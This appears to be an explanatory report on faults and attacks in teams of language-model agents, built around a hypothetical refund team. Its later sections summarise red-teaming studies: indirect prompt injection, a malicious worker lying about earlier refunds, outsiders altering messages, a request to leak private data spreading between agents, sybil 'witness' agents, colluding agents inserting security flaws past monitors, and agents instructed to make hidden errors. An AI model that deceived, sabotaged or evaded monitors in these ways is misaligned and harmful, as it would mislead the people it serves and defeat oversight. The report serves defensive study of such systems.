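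| System | What was delayed | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent demonstration | Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Two-agent demonstration | Message | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

One second of delay apparently slowed ChatDev by most of a minute on average. Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that a small disturbance can spread through many later interactions and model calls, and that delaying a message does more harm than delaying a model call.

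The medians don't support the second conclusion for ChatDev. The delayed model call added a median of about 14 seconds and the delayed message about seven, which reverses the order of the means. The means are also several times larger than the medians, so a minority of very slow cases must account for much of the average.

The first conclusion is uncertain too. When agents work in turn, a one-second pause should normally add one second to the run. To add 48, it would also have to lengthen later steps, for instance by triggering a timeout and a retry. Seyedghorban and colleagues don't show which later steps took longer. The extra time could also arise because ChatDev's agents write new text in every run, and some conversations are longer than others. Because the injected delay is only one second, each second of this variation changes the amplification by one.

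The paper doesn't report how long clean runs take or how much they vary, which makes it hard to tell whether the 48-second difference is due to chance. If repeated runs of the same task had a standard deviation of about three and a half minutes, then with 150 independent runs in each condition, chance alone would produce a difference of 48 seconds or more, in either direction, about one time in 20. The medians are some evidence of a real slowdown, because random variation should make about as many runs faster as slower. But they would also rise if the model provider happened to be busier during the delayed runs.

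The engineers could separate these explanations with a few more runs. They could first compare two sets of clean runs, calculating the amplification as if the second set had received a delay. If the result were also around 48, the delay would explain little. They could then inject delays of 1, 10 and 60 seconds. A delay that only adds waiting time would lengthen the runs in proportion, one that triggers a timeout would cause a jump at the time limit, and random variation would produce neither pattern. The traces would also show whether the slow runs contained extra model calls or retries. For the refund team, the engineers would also have to check the sums paid, because amplification measures only run time.

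## What happens when messages are lost, cut short or altered?

A late report usually only delays the refund team, but one that never arrives, loses its last clause or contains a wrong figure can change what the agents conclude about the order. Much of the evidence on these faults comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks. The tasks involve an online shop, a site's administration pages, a discussion forum, software repairs and office work. Most teams have the same four roles as the refund team: planner, worker, verifier and decision agent.

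### From the network to the customer

The study follows each fault through four stages: source, symptom, consequence and outcome. Suppose the source is a connection that breaks while the worker is sending its report. The symptom is what the receiving agent sees, a report without its last clause. The consequence is that the verifier records that the shop has refunded nothing so far, and the outcome is a payment of $140. The older sequence of fault, error and failure has no separate stage for the symptom, although the symptom is the only stage the receiver can observe directly.

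Zhou and colleagues took their list of possible faults from 31 technical standards and earlier studies and sorted it into 29 categories. Two researchers sorted the faults independently, and their agreement was between 0.79 and 0.86 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Researchers disturbed the network in 3,600 runs to find out which disturbances lead to which symptoms. In 36.0% of the runs, no agent saw any of the listed symptoms. In runs with a fixed delay, the message was late 58.3% of the time and timed out the other 41.7%. Lost packets, brief partitions and broken connections also caused timeouts, so a timeout in the log isn't enough to identify the cause.

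Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message, because checksums detected the damage and the packets were resent. A team could therefore pass thousands of tests with damaged packets without any agent reading a damaged report. To test whether the verifier would notice a wrong refund amount, engineers have to change the text before the sender computes the checksum or after the network's checks.

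Agents did not receive duplicate messages when packets were duplicated, but they did when software above the network retried a message. Each retry is a new and valid message, so the network does not discard it.

### Loud and silent failures

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues applied six types of fault directly to the messages between agents. One type removed an action request, and the other five affected the evidence handoff near the end of the workflow. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 89.4% changed something in the team's later work and 80.2% ended in task failure. In 1,457 runs, the team's work changed but the task still succeeded.

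The kinds of fault differed less in how often they caused failure than in how often anything signalled it. Failure rates ranged from 73.4% for timeouts to 85.5% for messages cut short. The share of failures that were silent ranged from zero to 76.2%:

| Fault | What it would mean for the refund team | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence lost | The worker's report never reaches the verifier | 0% |
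| Evidence too late | The report misses the verifier's deadline | 0% |
| Request lost | The planner's request never reaches the worker | 2.3% |
| Old evidence delivered | Last week's report arrives instead of today's | 10.0% |
| Evidence altered | The report gives the earlier refund as $16 | 26.3% |
| Evidence cut short | The report loses the clause about the $60 | 76.2% |

Messages cut short accounted for 69.6% of silent failures. This figure is based on the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, so it could change if the failures with incomplete records followed a different pattern.

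A missing message is easy to detect because the program waiting for it eventually times out. A shortened message stops the timer and passes the format check, so the verifier can detect the problem only if it has information about what the message should have contained.

In one run on the forum tasks, the worker's message lost three required fields but remained readable. The verifier accepted it, and the log recorded no detection of the loss and no attempt to recover. The team's answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the required evidence was missing.

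### Why models overlook missing content

Telling the verifier to look for missing information may not be enough, because language models are poor at spotting omissions even when they have the complete original to compare. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 score of 69.6%. When the researchers inserted extra lines into poems instead, three models they tested found nearly all of the added lines.

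Their models are now old, but newer studies have found the same pattern. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They made a flawed copy of each accurate note and recorded whether the model gave the flawed copy a lower score. The eight versions of the checker scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when content was added or altered, but in 50% to 63% when content was omitted. Guessing would give 50%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models reviewing answer keys caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

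Chen and colleagues point out that a reviewer can read and challenge an added item, but has to work out the full list again to find a missing one. Fu and colleagues suggest that language models have trouble noticing gaps because they process text by giving different weights to the words in front of them, and a gap contains no word to weight. To test this, they put a marker wherever a line was missing, and scores rose by an average of 35.7%.

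The refund team's verifier is in a worse position than these models because it has only the worker's report, with no complete version for comparison. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) shows a similar problem with the summaries that agents pass to one another, which can keep a fact but drop the rule that limits its use. For example, a finding might be that the shop owes the customer $80 once the courier confirms the damage. If the summary leaves out the courier's confirmation, the decision agent can't tell that there was a condition.

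Listing the expected facts helps a verifier find omissions. Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts established in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions detected only 36.9% of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. For the refund team, the list could be short and fixed: the price, the delivery date, any earlier refunds and the reason for the claim. The verifier would then check for specific facts, such as earlier refunds, which is easier than checking whether anything is missing.

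Software that shortens a message on purpose can also mark the cut. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, counted 518 tool results that the harness had cut and marked as cut. When the marker came with advice on recovering the missing part, the agent next made a narrower query in 76.9% of cases. With a marker alone, it did so in 44.0% of cases, though there were only 50 of these. The harness didn't assign the two kinds of marker at random, so the difference may partly reflect the commands that produced the results.

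Unmarked gaps also occur in services that are working as designed. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited an agent's access to 15 scientific databases and confirmed 91 failures. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. The agent generally told the user when a service refused access, but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete. In the shop, an order database that returns only the ten latest transactions could also hide the $60 refund, even with no network fault.

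### A second path for the evidence

In the sequential and hierarchical topologies, the worker's evidence has only one path to the final decision. The flat topology in this study keeps the sequential chain but also sends a copy of the evidence directly to the decision agent.

When faults occurred, teams with a flat topology succeeded in 53.0% of runs, sequential teams in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%. Changing the model made much less difference than changing the topology. In a matched comparison, switching to another of the three models turned 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs into successes, while switching to the flat topology did so for 19.3% to 27.0%.

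Almost all of this advantage came from faults that occurred after the paths divided. When the worker's evidence was lost on its way to the verifier, moving from the sequential to the flat topology raised success by 66.5 percentage points. When a request to the worker or an observation from a tool was lost, the topologies' success rates differed by less than one percentage point. If the order database leaves out the $60, both copies of the worker's report will leave it out too.

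The benefit was also smaller for altered evidence, at 42.3 points. A decision agent can use a single report as it is, but has to choose between two that conflict. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied this choice in pairs of agents. The second agent had its own evidence, such as retrieved documents or the structure of a database, and sometimes also received the first agent's answer. Of 2,667 questions that the second agent could answer correctly on its own, it got 297 (11.1%) wrong after reading the first agent's answer. The highest rate for any combination of model and test was 32%.

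The second agent was usually copying, since its wrong answer matched the one in the message in 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined. Telling it to prioritize its own evidence didn't reduce the problem, nor did letting it answer before it saw the message. Ignoring all messages wouldn't solve the problem either, because removing correct ones lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points in three of the tests. So the refund team's verifier may accept a report that there were no earlier refunds even after it finds the $60 in the database. A malicious agent could exploit the same tendency.

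The second path helped least when messages were cut short. The table shows failure rates for the flat topology when the fault affected the worker's evidence.

| Tasks | Evidence lost | Evidence cut short | Evidence altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion forum | 0–7.3% | 97.7% | 66.7% |
| Software repair | 0–21.1% | 100.0% | 3.1% |
| Office work | 0–57.1% | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| Online shop | 46.7–100.0% | 53.0% | 99.6% |

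The first column gives the range over the three models and includes only tasks that succeeded in a clean run, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Still, on software repairs, losing the whole message caused failure in at most about a fifth of runs, while losing part of it caused failure in every run, even though a complete copy had reached the decision agent. This is probably because a missing message leaves only the complete copy to use, while a shortened one reaches the verifier, which approves it. The scoring may add to the effect, because a run could fail for accepting incomplete evidence.

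The flat topology therefore reduced failures overall but barely reduced silent ones. In a matched set of runs, the overall failure rate fell from 94.6% with the sequential topology to 32.1% with the flat one, while silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. About half of the remaining failures were silent. If the refund team added a second path, its engineers would see far fewer errors in the logs but almost as many unexplained overpayments.

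### Getting the information again

A team can also recover without a second path if an agent has a reason to look at the source again. The tasks on administration pages are the clearest example, because the worker reads one table after another before it reports. The table below gives success rates when Zhou and colleagues removed one message from tasks that had succeeded in a clean run.

| Message lost | Model | Sequential topology | Hierarchical topology | Flat topology |
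|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Request | Qwen3.5-9B | 72.4% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Request | Qwen3.8-27B | 56.2% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Observation | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Observation | Qwen3.5-9B | 75.9% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Observation | Qwen3.8-27B | 35.4% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| Evidence | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% |
| Evidence | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
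| Evidence | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With the sequential and hierarchical topologies, DeepSeek lost an observation in 110 runs. The worker later received another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the fault removed the evidence handoff instead, the worker had already finished its search. None of those runs contained another tool call, and none succeeded.

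When the evidence handoff is lost in the flat topology, a complete copy remains, so the run is close to a repeated clean run. At least 94% of these runs succeeded, which suggests that ordinary variation between runs explains little of the much lower success rates elsewhere in the table.

Recovery of this kind depends on the task. On the forum, software and office tasks, no run succeeded after losing a request or an observation, and the logs contained no later attempt to get the missing evidence. The refund team's work is more like these tasks if its worker queries the order database once and then writes its report.

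*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) found a similar rule in a harness that was cutting messages during ordinary use. The study examined a single agent that finds the causes of computer faults in records of an operating system's activity. The agent's harness cut long tool results at a fixed length, although even the longest prompt filled less than 6% of the space the model could read. It cut 3,827 of 11,189 results and always removed the end, so one list in the cut results reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%.

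The researchers then repaired the harness and reintroduced the cut on purpose. The agent identified the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, but the median number of tool calls was 68 with the cut and 53 without it. They then reversed the order of the data so that the cut removed the list naming the faulty process. They expected accuracy to fall, but the agent again succeeded in all 15 runs, with a median of 76 calls. The faulty process was the busiest on the machine, so it appeared near the top of other tables.

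On a recording from a larger system, where the faulty process didn't stand out, the agent succeeded in three of six runs with complete results and none of five with cut ones. With so few runs, all three successes would fall in the first group by chance about one time in eight, and Sehgal and colleagues consider the effect on accuracy unsettled. It is better established that cut results make the agent do extra work. The refund shop's engineers should therefore count database queries as well as correct refunds, because a rise in queries may show that messages are losing content before any customer gets the wrong sum.

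Other harnesses could make the same cut. Sehgal and colleagues inspected seven agent frameworks and found one that keeps only the first 500 characters when it shortens a tool's output, and another that deletes the middle of any result over 20,000 characters. A refund recorded in the deleted part would be missing every time the worker repeated the query.

### Resending, checking and fetching again

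Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. The first resends messages that don't arrive and discards duplicates. The second checks that the evidence is complete and that it belongs to the right task, and gets it again from the source if either check fails.

The two kinds of protection repaired different faults. Resending messages and discarding duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% for lost and duplicated messages, but did little for damaged evidence. Checking evidence and fetching it again raised success from 55.6% to 100% for shortened messages and from 50.0% to 100% for evidence about the wrong item. Of the 106 failures without protection, the first kind repaired 72 and the second repaired the other 34. A refund team that only resends messages would therefore still be vulnerable to the missing clause.

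The perfect scores come from a small group of tasks with known faults. When messages were cut short on forum tasks, checking and refetching raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8%. This matched the rate in clean runs, so the remaining failures had other causes.

The check also depends on someone specifying what counts as complete evidence. If the shop's list doesn't include earlier refunds, a report without the $60 passes. Even if it does, a report that wrongly gives $16 may pass, because the field is present and the number is plausible. Querying the database again would expose the error, but the protection does that only when the check fails. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that always fetched the evidence again. In clean runs it made two more web requests than the selective version (13 instead of 11 with the sequential topology), which is worthwhile for a $140 refund.

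Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy arrives undamaged. A further experiment applied the fault to the replacement evidence as well, and finally to every path to the decision agent. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with and without both kinds of protection.

| Where the evidence was corrupted | Sequential topology | Flat topology |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0 without, 18 with | 18 without, 18 with |
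| First handoff and replacement evidence | 0 without, 0 with | 18 without, 18 with |
| Every path | 0 without, 0 with | 0 without, 0 with |

The last row is realistic for a refund team whose harness shortens every long message. If the verifier noticed that the report was incomplete and asked for it again, the harness would cut the replacement at the same point. The direct copy to the decision agent would lose the clause too. In the main experiment, the flat topology's copy left the worker before the interceptor could act on it, so the 53.0% success rate was measured with a second path that didn't share the fault.

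### What the 80% failure rate depends on

The overall failure rate of 80.2% depends on which topologies Zhou and colleagues tested. About 97% of runs failed with each of the two single-path topologies and 47% with the flat one, and all three topologies had almost the same number of runs.

The average failure rate also depends on the choice of faults. Five of the six affected the evidence handoff, after the worker had finished its search. Teams often recovered from earlier losses on the administration pages, so more early faults would have lowered the failure rate there. But they recovered from none of the earlier losses on the forum, software and office tasks, so a different mix of faults would not necessarily have lowered the average.

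The rule for success raised the failure rate by an unknown amount. For tasks that rely on evidence, a run could fail even with the right answer if the delivered evidence didn't support it, as in the forum example. With a single path, the fault removed or damaged the evidence that the rule required, so the test design itself made failure likely. The published rates don't separate wrong answers from right answers without support. The rule is sensible for an auditor, who would object if the decision agent paid the correct $80 without knowing about the earlier refund, but engineers who want to predict overpayments need to know how often the amount was wrong.

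All the teams used the AutoGen framework and fairly light models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters). Stronger models might query the database again without being told to, but no model can use a clause that it never receives and cannot look up. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), another fault-injection study, found milder effects from communication faults.

The rate also applies only to runs in which a fault has occurred, and there is little evidence on how often faults occur. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) classified 944 problems that developers had reported in 21 projects and found that orchestration and execution problems were the most common. That category can include faulty messages. In one report, a manager agent sent structured data to a program that expected plain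 text. Developers can report only the problems they notice, so these reports probably miss many silent failures.

Harness logs give a more direct count of one kind of loss. In the coding agents that *TurnCost* covers, only 0.92% of tool results were marked as cut short, but 367 of 600 runs (61%) contained at least one. The markers made these cuts visible, and many probably did no harm. The refund shop's engineers could get a more useful figure by counting how often a report in their own log differs from the text that the verifier's model received.

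## What can one malicious agent do to the rest?

A malicious agent can choose to hide the earlier $60 refund only when doing so will make the shop overpay, whereas a faulty connection drops clauses from the refund team's reports whether or not they matter. In published experiments, one hostile agent has often changed a whole team's result, as has an outsider able to alter the messages to one agent. Adding agents to check the work may help less than expected, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

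### How malice differs from a random fault

The refund team's robustness score of 65% for a missing last clause predicts the damage from a fault that affects orders at random. But a malicious worker that notices which orders the decision agent looks up itself can lie about the others and succeed almost every time.

An attacker can also wait, for example by reporting honestly for weeks until a large refund comes along. Its messages look plausible because it writes them to convince the reader. An interceptor that alters figures at random might turn $60 into $6,000, which a verifier could easily reject. A malicious worker, by contrast, could write that it had checked the history twice and found no refunds. If the verifier then asked for the list of transactions, the worker could send a false one.

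Attackers can reach the team in different ways. An agent may be hostile from the start, for example if an outside supplier built it to approve false claims. An attacker may also take control of an honest agent through text it reads, such as a complaint that contains hidden instructions. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because models receive instructions and data as the same kind of text and can confuse them. Or an outsider may alter the messages between honest agents without controlling any of them.

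Digital signatures help mainly against outsiders who tamper with messages. The sender computes a signature with a secret key, so an outsider who changes the text can't produce a matching one, though they could easily recompute a checksum. Signatures don't stop a hostile or hijacked agent from lying, because it can sign false messages with its own key.

### Four participants to withstand one liar

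Distributed computing has a classical result on how many honest participants a group needs if some may lie. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Engineers now call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, including telling different things to different recipients. Without signatures, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group. To tolerate f Byzantine participants, a group therefore needs at least

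n = 3f + 1

Three agents can't reliably coordinate if one of them lies. Suppose a verifier tells a payment agent and an accounts agent whether to pay or hold a refund, and those two agents then tell each other what they heard. They must both do the same thing, and must follow the verifier if it is honest. The payment agent hears "pay" from the verifier, but the accounts agent reports having heard "hold".

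The payment agent can't tell whether the accounts agent is lying or the verifier gave two different orders, because it sees the same messages in both cases. It must therefore act the same way in both, and it must pay because the verifier may be honest. If the verifier is the liar, the accounts agent has received "hold" from the verifier and "pay" from the payment agent. By the same reasoning it must hold, so one honest agent pays while the other holds.

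Adding a fourth participant, such as an agent that writes to the customer, solves the problem. The verifier sends its order to the other three, they tell one another which order they received, and each follows the majority of its three reports.

| Who lies | What each honest recipient has | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts agent, which claims to have heard "hold" | Two reports of "pay" and one of "hold" | Both honest recipients pay |
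| The verifier, which tells two agents "pay" and one "hold" | Two reports of "pay" and one of "hold" | All three recipients pay |

Tolerating two liars takes seven participants and another round of messages. With only six participants, the two liars could act together as one liar does in a group of three.

The result guarantees that the honest agents will agree, but not that they will agree on the right answer. If a malicious verifier tells everyone to pay $140, the honest agents will agree to overpay. The result also assumes that honest agents do their part correctly and that an attacker can't join under several names.

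The shop could instead have several verifiers check each order and let an ordinary program count their votes. A verifier then can't tell different agents different things, so if the honest verifiers are always right, 2f + 1 verifiers are enough to outvote f malicious ones, or three verifiers for one liar.

### When honest voters make the same mistake

The table shows how often the majority is wrong if each honest verifier misjudges 10% of orders and one malicious verifier always votes for the wrong sum.

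| Verifiers, including one malicious | Honest verifiers err independently | Honest verifiers all err on the same orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 10% |

Each added pair of verifiers cuts the error rate sharply if the verifiers' mistakes are independent, but only adds cost if their mistakes are identical. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was about 60% across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% for random choice. Across 349 models on another set, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in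 the answer key could explain part of this, because two accurate models that both gave the right answer would then count as sharing an error.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

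These studies compare different models. Verifiers that are copies of one model, given the same instructions and the same report, would probably agree on wrong answers even more often. If one copy accepts a false report, the others are likely to accept it too, so a single malicious worker could win most of the honest verifiers' votes without controlling any of them.

### A Byzantine test of language models

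Some researchers argue that language models can tolerate more faulty participants than the classical bound allows, because they can judge what they read. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected seven agents in six topologies: a complete graph, where every agent hears from every other; a star, where all messages pass through the centre; a chain; a tree; a layered network; and a random network. The tasks were school mathematics and a safety test of whether models respond appropriately to questions, including harmless ones that sound dangerous.

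In a first experiment, six of the seven agents were "malicious", yet the group answered 70% to 90% of the mathematics questions correctly. When the agents were connected in a star, the group answered 90% of the safety questions correctly with a strong agent at the centre and 10% with a weak agent at the centre.

Zheng and colleagues then added a protocol that weights answers by confidence. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. For each answer r, the protocol then computes

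average confidence in r = (sum of its supporters' confidence) ÷ (number of supporters)

The answer with the highest average confidence wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties. In one version, agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers estimates it from the model's internal activity.

With the internal estimate, the group was right on every question in every topology. The last column of the table shows how many individual agents also ended with the right answer.

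| Topology | Group correct in mathematics, stated confidence | Group correct on safety, stated confidence | Individual agents correct, internal estimate (both tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 90% | 30% | 100% |
| Star, strong agent at the centre | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Random | 100% | 30% | 57% |
| Layered | 90% | 30% | 57% |
| Tree | 100% | 20% | 57% |
| Chain | 100% | 40% | 43% |
| Star, weak agent at the centre | 90% | 20% | 29% |

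The "malicious" agents in these tests were weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show that a team of seven can withstand six attackers. In the first mathematics experiment, more than half of the weaker models' initial answers must have been right, because 63% to 71% of all initial answers were. Zheng and colleagues also used only 10 questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to answer them correctly and weak ones didn't.

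A real attacker could exploit the voting rule. One agent with a confidence of 0.95 beats six with 0.90, so a single strong agent can prevail over six weak ones. A malicious agent could also prevail over six honest ones by falsely claiming full confidence. The internal estimate is harder to fake, but the shop can compute it only for models whose internals it can read.

### Early tests with one faulty agent

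In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six multi-agent systems based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, deliberately making one agent at a time faulty. In one method, a language model rewrote the agent's role description so that the agent would do its usual job while making errors that others would overlook. In the other, a program inserted errors into the agent's messages.

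In the 2024 study, performance fell on average by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. Zhou and colleagues later found almost no difference between hierarchical and sequential teams when messages went missing. The hierarchies in the two studies differed, however. In the 2024 systems, a judge or similar agent saw several answers to the same problem, whereas in the later hierarchical teams the evidence had only one path. The extra answers seem to protect a team more than a coordinator does.

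The effect also depended on the model. With GPT-3.5, the rewritten role description lowered performance by 11.4%, about as much as inserted errors did. With GPT-4o, it lowered performance by 18.2%, compared with 11.3% for inserted errors. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4o's greater ability to follow the instruction to make hidden errors. A more capable model can therefore be better at sabotage as well as verification.

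Some inserted errors improved the results, because an obvious mistake led another agent to ask for a correction, and that correction also fixed an older mistake. An attacker would therefore avoid obvious mistakes.

The study also tested two repairs: telling every agent to challenge what it received, and adding an inspector to review all messages. In a programming team with a linear structure, a coder rewritten to be faulty had reduced the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two repairs together raised it to 75.0. The faulty coder didn't adapt to the inspector, so the repairs might recover less of the lost score against a real attacker.

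### An outsider between honest agents

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) left every agent in the team honest and gave an outside agent, also based on a language model, access to the messages reaching one of them. The outside agent knew the team's task but not how the team was organised or which models it used. After each exchange, it judged whether its last message had brought it closer to its goal and wrote the next one accordingly.

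One goal was to stop the team from answering, and this succeeded in 63.8% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the topology, task and framework. The other was to make the team produce something specific. On programming tasks, this was an unrequested function that listed the user's files. On multiple-choice questions, it was the letter four places after the right one, such as F instead of B. The table shows success rates for the second goal in the AutoGen framework.

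| Task | Chain | Tree | Complete graph | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Physics questions | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 96.9% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 76.8% |

In a chain, no other path carried the original message, so the false one usually reached the end. In the other topologies, agents had more chances to challenge a strange answer. They rarely objected to the extra function, probably because the program still did what the user had asked for. The false answer letter was unusually easy to spot, since these questions normally have only four options, A to D. A believable wrong sum, such as $140 for the grinder, might get through more often.

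The attacker's position mattered too. In a complete graph with three agents, success on the biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the outsider altered messages to the last speaker instead of the second.

Results differed sharply between two software-writing teams. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75.7% of the time, whichever agent the outsider chose. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the chief technology officer or the programmer. He and colleagues point out that ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, and that only the technology officer and the programmer help write code. In the refund team, messages to the verifier and the decision agent similarly need more protection than thank-you notes to the customer.

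### A live platform with more than 100 agents

The teams in these experiments had only a few agents and a single task. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting, trading and messaging for weeks. The attacks, like an earlier live exercise called *Agents of Chaos*, tested for harm that spreads between agents. They revealed four risks that a test of one agent would miss.

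The first was propagation, in which one message asked an agent to reveal private data and pass the request on. All six agents in the test group received it and complied, and it then circulated for more than 12 minutes. The agents made over 100 model calls at their owners' expense and stopped only when they hit limits on their activity.

Another risk is what Microsoft calls amplification. The testers got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. When one agent objected, others downvoted its comment. Nothing in the discussion indicated who the attacker was.

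In the trust capture attack, one attacker registered three agents that told the same false story and named one another as witnesses. The attack exploited the targets' caution. Some checked with the witnesses and then disclosed private information. One agent refused, writing that "a chorus is not a credential." The attack breaks an assumption of the Byzantine bound because one attacker counted as three participants. Ten participants could in theory tolerate three liars, but the attacker could then register a fourth and exceed that limit.

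The last risk was that an attacker could stay hidden. One attacker used an honest agent to collect another person's medical details. The agent rewrote the request in its own words, so the target never saw where it came from. Only a record of messages across the whole network could have revealed the source.

A few agents also began warning others about suspicious messages without being told to, and other agents later repeated their wording when refusing attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research reports all of this as case studies without overall success rates, so they show that such attacks can happen but not how often.

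### ORBIT: the same defences against different attackers

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure such rates while changing one part of the test at a time. Its software runs teams of agents in five kinds of scenario: web browsing, programming, desktop work, airline customer service and sharing limited resources. Customer service is the closest to the refund team, but the published experiments cover only the other four.

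In one programming scenario, several agents fixed different problems in the same project. A malicious agent tried to insert a security weakness, either alone or with a partner. The table shows how often the attack succeeded under each defence.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 64% | 40% |
| A monitor that checks each action | 12% | 30% |
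| A guardian agent that also sees past actions | 12% | 34% |
| A separate model that summarises tool results | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and the guardian greatly reduced attacks by one agent, but no defence made a statistically detectable difference to attacks by the colluding pair. A shop that tested its monitor only on single attackers would therefore learn little about its protection against colluding pairs.

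A defence that fails in one setting can work in another. Security instructions did little against the compromised agent, but they reduced the share of harmful browsing requests that an team of Qwen3-235B agents with a coordinator carried out from 36% to 7%. The same model carried out 17% of those requests when it worked alone, so testing a single agent would have understated the risk to an undefended team.

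### What defences cost honest agents

A verifier that rejects every message will stop all the false ones, but it will also stop legitimate refunds. Engineers therefore need to measure how often a defence blocks legitimate work.

ORBIT reports blocked actions, which are similar but not identical to refused messages. When no attacker was present, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of tasks. The agents usually recovered by trying again, and the share of tasks they completed didn't change detectably. The defence that summarised tool results hurt performance more, reducing the share of programming problems solved by 9.2 percentage points whether or not there was an attack.

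False alarms are expensive when a person has to review them. If one refund in 1,000 involved an attack and the shop's monitor had the same 28% false-alarm rate, staff would review about 280 honest refunds for every attack. Hagag and colleagues eliminated the false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but this raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%. The right sensitivity depends on how much a review costs and how much an attacker could steal.

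Checks by other agents have drawbacks too. In the linear programming team that Huang and colleagues tested, telling agents to challenge one another lowered the score from 76.2 to 74.6 when nobody was faulty, though a difference this small could be chance. On Microsoft's platform, low reputation scores restricted access to some tools, so the votes against the agent that questioned the false accusation could have cut an honest participant's access.

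### Why a fixed list of attackers overstates safety

Hagag and colleagues warn that their attacks follow fixed templates, which probably makes the defences look better than they are. A 12% success rate means 12% of the attempts with those templates worked. A real attacker could discard the templates that fail and look for better attacks.

Wording alone can change an attack's success rate substantially. He et al. tested an outsider with the same goal at three levels of persuasiveness. In a complete graph using AutoGen, the attack's success rate on the biology questions rose from 13.6% to 30.3% to 43.9%. A test library that contained only the least persuasive version would have underestimated the danger by a factor of about three.

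Fixed lists of attacks also become less informative with use. Engineers repair the team until it withstands every attack on the list, and after that a good score may show only that the team recognises those attacks. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

An adaptive attacker reads the team's replies and changes its approach, as the outsider in the communication study did. In a copy of the refund shop, it could learn that the verifier always asks about earlier refunds and prepare an answer. A generated attacker is one that a language model writes for the system under test. Huang and colleagues' method rewrites an agent's existing role description, so engineers could use it to produce a hostile version of each agent in the refund team, including those nobody had suspected.

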